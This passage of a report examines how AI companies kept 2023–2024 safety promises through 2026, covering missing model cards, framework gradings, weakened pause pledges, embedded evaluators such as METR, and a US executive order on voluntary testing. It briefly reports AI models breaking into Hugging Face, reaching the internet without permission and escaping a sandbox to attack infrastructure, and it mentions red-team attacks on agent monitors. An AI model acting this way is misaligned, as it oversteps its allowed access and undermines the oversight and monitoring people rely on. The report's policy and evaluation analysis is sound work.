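The easiest promise to check was to publish a framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. At least four of the original 16 signatories therefore had not published one ten months after the deadline, though some of them may have stopped building frontier models.

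### Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on March 25, 2025, and published nothing about safety testing, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Fortune (2025) reported that Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Such a lead would put the model within the scope of the White House promises on either reading. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental".

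The card came out on April 16, 22 days after the launch, along with a "preview" version of essentially the same model. The six-page card did not mention outside testing. On April 28, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. A longer report followed in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

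Google can defend its timing because neither text says when a report is due. Its "experimental" label is a poor excuse, because the White House promises concern public releases and anyone could use the model. Its silence about testers is harder to defend, because the companies had promised in Seoul to explain how governments take part in assessing their models, and Google named the institute only after months of pressure. The lawmakers asked Google to adopt three rules that would have prevented most of the dispute had they been in the Seoul text: define deployment as the moment the public gets access, set a timetable for safety reports, and name its outside testers and the dates of their work.

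OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April 2025 and announced that it would not publish a safety report. It said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, since o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, OpenAI also cited its 2023 blog post on AI governance, apparently *Moving AI governance forward*, which reproduces the White House promises. OpenAI's defence holds if "current industry frontier" in those promises means the frontier on the day of release, but not if it means the frontier of July 2023, because GPT-4.1 was clearly stronger than the GPT-4 of that time.

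A model can matter to safety even if it isn't one of the most advanced. SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming, built a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated tests. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic or allow misuse. The comparison favored GPT-4o because SplxAI had written the instructions for that model, and OpenAI had warned that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit ones. The researchers got better results after spending four or five hours writing new instructions. Many businesses would have upgraded without doing that work, and OpenAI could have warned them in a safety report.

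xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could hardly argue that its model was behind the frontier. It presented Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, as the smartest AI in the world, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Eight days later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI had published no safety tests for Grok 4 or its predecessors, and had not answered when asked whether a system card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". xAI had not made the White House promises, but it had signed in Seoul.

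xAI later published a first model card and a risk framework. A post by the watchdog AI Lab Watch, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects to the rule on misalignment, which allows release if the model is dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. For misuse, xAI's limit was an answer to fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, but the same post notes that the company did not reveal whether it had met the limit. Critics often ask for numerical thresholds because outsiders can check them. xAI supplied two, and one was very lax while the other came without a result.

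### What companies published in 2026

By September 2026, leading American developers usually published something about safety with a new model. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), written after a week in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models, found the evidence hard to compare because companies often run different tests, or run the same benchmark with different versions, tools and settings. The 2023 promises commit companies to reporting their safety evaluations but do not specify which ones to run.

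According to gentic.news' *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro Released Without Safety Evaluations, Raising Alarm* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5 without a system card for Pro. The article is an AI-generated summary of a single forum post, so it is weak evidence. If the article is right, a company can document one version of a model while selling a more capable one that outsiders know little about.

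Chinese developers have published much less. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine had results by launch day, and 813 had no safety disclosure at all.

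The percentage needs careful reading because it gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship, starts before anyone had promised to report anything, and comes without an equivalent count for American companies. Only one of the nine developers, Z.ai (then called Zhipu), was an original signatory in Seoul. The figure of nine at launch is still strikingly low, because all nine are major developers and several release weights that they cannot recall.

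Companies may have tested more than they published, and some testing certainly took place. The ChinAI newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and placed nine of them in its medium-risk category. However, CAICT has mostly reported its results without naming the models, so the results are of little use to someone choosing between models.

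Disclosure may be improving. In December 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had published a policy for managing systemic risks, with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax disclosed that its new model, M4, could escape a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure in tests. The company withheld some abilities from the public version and planned to offer them to a few Chinese research institutions. Ma writes for the Global Times, a state-run newspaper with a reason to present Chinese companies as responsible, but MiniMax had little to gain by inventing this test result.

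### How outsiders graded the promises

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI went further than METR's comparison by scoring twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, with a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion, which gave 54%. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by copying what its competitors already do.

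Companies had the most to gain from copying each other in governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision. The combined best score there was 75%, while the median was 20%. Anthropic described something close to an executive risk officer in detail, but most companies scored zero on having one, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Companies had less to copy in risk analysis, where the combined best score was only 39%. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

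The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Siméon Campos also co-wrote the scoring study, so SaferAI graded companies partly on whether they had adopted its own researchers' idea of good risk management. A reader who thinks AI is too new for methods from nuclear power would accept the scores as accurate but draw a different conclusion from them. The study is useful to that reader too because it publishes its reasons, which lets them ignore the criteria they reject.

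The study also grades only documents, so a company could score well while ignoring its framework, or score badly while testing very carefully. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face attack, for example, went beyond anything in its framework, which dealt mainly with capability thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, tries to cover conduct as well. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence up to June 3 on nine companies and 37 indicators, from system cards and benchmark scores to whistleblowing policies and military contracts. Five companies also answered a survey. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

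| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

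Z.ai received a D- for its safety framework even though the institute found that it hadn't published one. According to the index, the grade largely reflects regulation in China. Z.ai had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025, so this is the clearest broken promise in either assessment. The institute also advised Mistral, another Seoul signatory, to publish a full framework. It gave DeepSeek the same advice, which DeepSeek may have followed with its December policy.

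Graders' opinions could affect this index more than they affect SaferAI's study, because each grader chose the weights. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven graders agreed or whether one harsh grader lowered a company's score. Several of them are known for warning about AI. David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of human extinction, and Sneha Revanur leads a group that lobbies for AI laws. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. A company that tests thoroughly but opposes such a ban loses credit on that indicator, though it is only one of ten in one area.

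Anthropic ranks first in both assessments but scores far below full marks. The matching results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the index's section on safety frameworks uses the same four headings as SaferAI's study: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. Both give companies credit for writing things down, which Anthropic does unusually well. The overall index grade is also a poor guide to pre-release testing, since it covers things like watermarks and user privacy. On risk assessment alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead.

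### Promises that depend on competitors

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time without clearly explaining why. Under the Seoul commitments, companies may change their frameworks but are asked to give their reasons publicly. Unless a company also lists its changes, outsiders will struggle to tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

OpenAI did disclose one such change. Its April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall risk does not rise. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Its previous policy had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

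The argument for such a clause is that the public gains nothing when a careful company loses a race to a less careful one. Suppose an expert needs ten hours to break OpenAI's safeguards but only one hour to break those on a rival's equally capable model. Attackers will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stronger safeguards will prevent little harm, and the inconvenience to honest users may send them to the rival as well.

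This reasoning is fairly convincing for misuse, where attackers can pick the weakest product, but it does not work for harm that a model does by itself. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face regardless of how careful other companies were, and a careless competitor would only have added more accidents. Even for misuse, the argument holds only while the rival's safeguards stay weak. If both companies have such a clause, each can cite the other's weak safeguards, and neither has a reason to improve first.

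The clause also requires OpenAI to know what safeguards a rival has. Anyone assessing Grok 4 in July 2025 had no system card to consult. A missing safety report therefore affects competitors as well as researchers, because competitors can assume the safeguards are weak and relax their own rules.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad that the company had updated the framework but accused it of quietly dropping a promise to test fine-tuned models, meaning existing models that it has trained further. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, read the clause as a sign that nothing the company says about safety is "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and his view is relevant to interpreting the institute's grades.

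Anthropic loosened its promise in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The Future of Life Institute describes the new version as a "walk-back on pause commitments" and wants Anthropic to reverse the change. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies had made pausing depend on what competitors do.

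The companies have a serious case for making their pledges to stop conditional. An unconditional pledge could remove the most careful developer from the frontier while the others carry on. A company may also be unable to keep such a pledge when billions of dollars depend on the next model, and a pledge offers no protection if nobody believes it. Announcing the condition in advance is arguably more honest.

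The critics reply that a pledge is useful only when keeping it requires a sacrifice. They argue that a company that will pause if everyone else does has promised very little, since it can count on somebody refusing. The Future of Life Institute makes this complaint about statements in which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. The pause would happen only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that all could verify. Neither company offered to pause first, and the statements did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

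Later in the year, both companies did hold back unilaterally. OpenAI paused training in the summer and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks. These decisions show that a company can loosen a promise and still act cautiously. But a firm pledge to pause would require stopping until the safeguards are good enough, however long that takes, which is a much bigger sacrifice than a delay of a few weeks.

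### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

When companies' promises depend on what their rivals do, the obvious remedy is for them all to agree on the same promise. OpenAI proposed this on September 9, 2026, six days after it released GPT-6 Astra. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, concedes on the company's behalf that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" (Lehane, 2026). He wants leading developers to start building voluntary standards immediately, with or without government help, while Congress works on binding ones.

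Lehane wants governments to set common "safety bars" for when and how development should slow or stop. A company that can meet a bar only by slowing the growth of its models' abilities should do so. Under the first voluntary standard, developers would monitor for models that pursue a goal in ways their users did not intend, and would show that they have effective safeguards. Lehane also wants a legal duty to warn an organisation promptly if a model has broken into its systems during development or testing, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

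The important change from Seoul would be a common threshold. In 2024, each company promised to respect limits it would choose for itself, so xAI could choose a limit that a model lying 49% of the time would meet. A common threshold would let outsiders compare companies directly, and a company that met it would have less reason to fear that a rival was doing less on safety.

Lehane's proposal does not yet specify a level of ability, a test, or a body to decide whether a company has passed. The Future of Life Institute had criticised the same omissions two months earlier. Lehane also writes that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard, as its Preparedness Framework requires, but does not offer to remove the framework's clause about rivals.

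Deciding which companies to include would also be difficult. Lehane wants mandatory rules to apply only to the "handful" of laboratories with the most capable models, and warns against using them to restrict open-weight models in general. This would spare small companies an unnecessary burden. However, open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so a developer outside the group could soon release a model comparable to one the members had agreed to hold back. Lehane therefore calls for compatible international standards, which would have to cover companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, neither of which was among the original signatories in Seoul.

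## METR inside Anthropic: how much outside evaluators can see and say

Somebody would have to check that companies keep to common safety limits of the kind Lehane proposes. Outsiders have tested unreleased models for years, but the tests have usually been short and on the company's terms. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside organisations whose staff work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees.

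### The usual terms for outside testers

Outside groups normally get a nearly finished model shortly before release and test it with their own methods. OpenAI has arranged such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups examined how well the model could work alone on long tasks, deceive people, plan laboratory work and hack. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that testers of an earlier model, o3, received early versions as well as the final launch candidates.

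Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time with o3 than with earlier models and expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

The company usually has a say in what the testers publish, as OpenAI did with METR's account of the gpt-oss review. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

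A company can also refuse a test altogether. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models, but the company declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### Six evaluators with desks at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It compared the team to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise.

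Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it also decides what falls into them.

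The first large report under these terms, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, came out on November 5. This matters for release decisions because faster progress leaves less time to build safeguards for each new model. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

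METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate relied on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The figure was lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

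Readers can't check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redaction categories sounded narrow in October but turned out to cover most of what mattered. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the table, readers might have assumed that the remaining evidence was all METR had.

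Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a reasonable safety argument, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would also want to withhold the information. In late November, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

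METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. This adds to the difficulty, because a different evaluator might have reached a different estimate from the same documents.

Even so, METR's access to private documents let it see uncertainty that outsiders could not have noticed. The risk report Anthropic published in August described the boost that AI gave its research as significant but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two"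 would have been more informative.

The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would probably have assumed a wider margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

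### Accenture, SecureBio and OpenAI's assessors

Anthropic has other outside evaluators besides METR. In its October announcement, it also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Accenture's work as red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, led by Faculty, its specialist AI business. The September announcement describes embedded evaluators in general as having access comparable to an employee's: they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. But Anthropic acknowledged that many details were unsettled, and that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

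Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A critical report from Accenture could therefore upset a company that is both its client and its supplier. Anthropic said in the announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet.

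OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

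Having four assessors makes OpenAI less dependent on one group's judgement, and two of them could in principle disagree in public. An agreed scope can still leave out the part of the company where something is going wrong. A short delay in publishing findings may give OpenAI time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but a warning published after a release can't influence the decision to release.

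### What the published findings have changed

METR has published several of its reviews after the models they discuss were released. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Opus 4.6 had then been on sale for about three months.

METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report did not support the report's conclusion. Part of that evidence was an internal survey about the use of Opus 4.6, which relied on a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic's summary of the results counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR expected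 Anthropic to revise the report, but the review did not change the release.

Other work has tested the companies' internal defences. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, it published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which it worked with a Redwood Research employee and also found new weaknesses. A company can use such findings to protect itself long before it considers a release. After the Hugging Face attack, few people would dispute that unreleased models need monitoring. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have heard in late May about the agent that was reaching the internet without permission, though somebody would still have had to act on the warning.

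SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra and DNA screening is still the clearest public example of an outside finding that changed a model before release. SecureBio had about three weeks and the right versions of the model, which may be more useful than employee-like access for finding a specific fault. Employee-like access is more useful for judging what a company tells the public about itself, as with the August risk report.

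### Levels of assurance

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI differ from audits in other industries, where an auditor checks a company's claims against a standard that the company did not write. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes to bring that practice to AI. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information and examine how the whole organisation manages safety and security, as well as how its models behave.

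The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader should have in an audit's result. The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems and is close to the best current practice. The company supplies much of the evidence at this level, so the auditor has to take a good deal on trust. Each higher level requires deeper access and leaves less to trust. At the fourth, verification is continuous and is meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, so the auditor must be able to tell whether the company has left out any documents. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

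The levels would have made the November report easier to interpret. METR had deep access, but it spent eleven weeks on one question. A reader told only that "independent evaluators work inside Anthropic" might assume they check everything all the time.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be independent, expert and well governed, and they discuss the risks of letting the audited company pay its auditors. Auditors who hope to keep a client have a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks them to be. A pooled fund would weaken that incentive, provided the companies paying into it could not choose their own auditors.

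### Testing without an invitation

These kinds of evaluators and auditors all need the company's cooperation. Independent researchers can test a released model without it, but their work looks a lot like misuse. A researcher who tries to get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot breaks the same rules as someone who wants to build a bomb, and the company may close the researcher's account or threaten legal action.

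*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers from having their accounts suspended, since they can't do much without one. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies for this second protection. Some companies already run access programmes for researchers, but the companies choose the participants and may leave out their harshest critics.

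Criminals might claim to be researchers to get the protection of a safe harbour. Vetting and rules of conduct reduce that risk, and a safe harbour need not protect anyone who causes real harm. A company's promise does not bind a public prosecutor, however, and it covers only what customers can use. An uninvited researcher could find a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 but could not test the model with its classifiers removed or read a private risk report.

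### The dispute over METR's independence

The harshest criticism of Anthropic's plan came before METR's November report. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

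Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR takes no money from developers for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. METR grew out of an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had financed at RAND, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits that this is unproven.

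METR's own publications are some evidence that it has not been captured. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and questioned the company's account of its early-warning threshold in November, and a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish such criticism. However, neither criticism stopped Anthropic from releasing a model, so they do not show what would happen if one did.

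Gyges's strongest point is that METR lacks the legal authority of bank examiners and can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it. Anthropic seems to accept that a voluntary arrangement is not enough. Amodei wants legislation to include auditing and embedded evaluators, and the company aims to have a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

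The shortage of people will take longer to fix. According to Gyges, METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it can grow, and Accenture can bring in staff on a scale that no nonprofit can match. But even with money, it takes time to find or train people who can tell a well-designed test from a misleading one. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are assessing, and that testing a complete agent, with all the software around the model, is still expensive.

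Companies also have a legitimate security concern, because every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. In March, attackers stole a key from METR that let them run up charges on public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and has since spent more on security. Its researchers already discussed unreleased models only by codename and only with colleagues on the same project, according to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026). Working on Anthropic's premises and equipment should reduce the risk further, because less material has to leave the building.

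Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors need a definite claim to check and an accepted way of checking it, and that the study of whether AI systems might escape human control has neither. Even perfectly independent and secure auditors would face this problem. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can work out what a good standard would be. On this view, the redactions in November not only made one estimate hard to verify but also kept other researchers from learning how to make a better one.

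## The 2026 US executive order: government tests without power to stop a release

METR and the other embedded evaluators can stay only as long as the companies want them. A government could make testing compulsory, but so far the United States has kept it voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, federal agencies test the most capable models before release if the developer agrees. The order gives the agencies no power to stop a release, whatever the tests find.

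### How the tests are meant to work

Most of the order is about defending computers. Agencies have to secure their own systems, help institutions such as rural hospitals and community banks get better defensive tools, and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with new models.

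Agencies first develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, including the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model qualifies.

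While a model is still in development, its developer can ask the government whether the model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order also sets no minimum length for the government's tests or for the partners' head start. A company could give the government two days and its partners one and still stay within the order's terms.

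The NSA's threshold also has a different effect from the thresholds in company frameworks. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires the company to strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches High or Critical. The government and its partners may get to use a model early if it reaches the NSA's threshold, but the developer has no duty to add a safeguard, delay the launch or respond to the results. Section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

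Early access can still prevent harm, because defenders can use a model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get it. Anthropic gave members of Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos Preview two months before the public got a comparable model. The order allows similar early access but doesn't guarantee it.

### The May draft and Biden's order

The order was a change of direction for an administration that had opposed most AI safety rules. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes the change largely to Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release.

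Trump planned to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two versions. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The final order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

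Thirty days is probably enough for many hacking tests. SecureBio had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra and found a serious fault in time for OpenAI to fix it. Ninety days would have allowed slower work, such as a laboratory trial like the eight-week one by Hong and colleagues, but it would also have been a heavy burden at the current pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days apart, so a 90-day review of the second would have had to begin before the first was released.

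By contrast, President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service finds some of the tasks in Biden's order and the 2026 order similar.

Neither Biden's order nor Trump's made companies wait for government approval before releasing a model. Biden's order required companies to report to the government, which depended largely on the companies' own tests. Trump's order lets the government run its own tests, but only on models that companies choose to submit. A better system would combine the reporting requirement with direct access to the models.

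### A framework that the public has not seen

The agencies had 60 days to work out the details. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that they had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. The official replied that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

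The next day, the White House discussed the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some smaller companies also attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), but later reports described smaller and open-source developers as mostly excluded.

The public knows the framework's contents only from people who were briefed on it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies run the review and want models as close to launch-ready as possible, which makes the results more relevant to the product but leaves less time to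 fix problems.

During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access. If so, this is the strictest part of the framework, because rules about release usually don't cover internal use. But limiting employees' access also gives companies a reason not to take part. Developers increasingly use their newest models for their own research, and a company that volunteered could lose up to a month of that work while its competitors continued theirs.

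Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Their developers avoid a review, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry the US government. The developers of those models would be unlikely to volunteer for a review anyway, and the government can test the models once they are public, as it did with Kimi K3.

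In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, because those developers know the rules and everyone else has to guess (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished, and the White House appears not to have released it since.

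### The testing centre and the September accord

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, already had a body for testing models. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an order of September 29, 2026, made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

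The centre tests models by agreement with their developers. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements, and Anthropic and OpenAI updated theirs (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The tests cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking (Desmarais, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*, 2026). The centre has also tested Chinese models and checked the safeguards that Anthropic repaired on Claude Fable 5.

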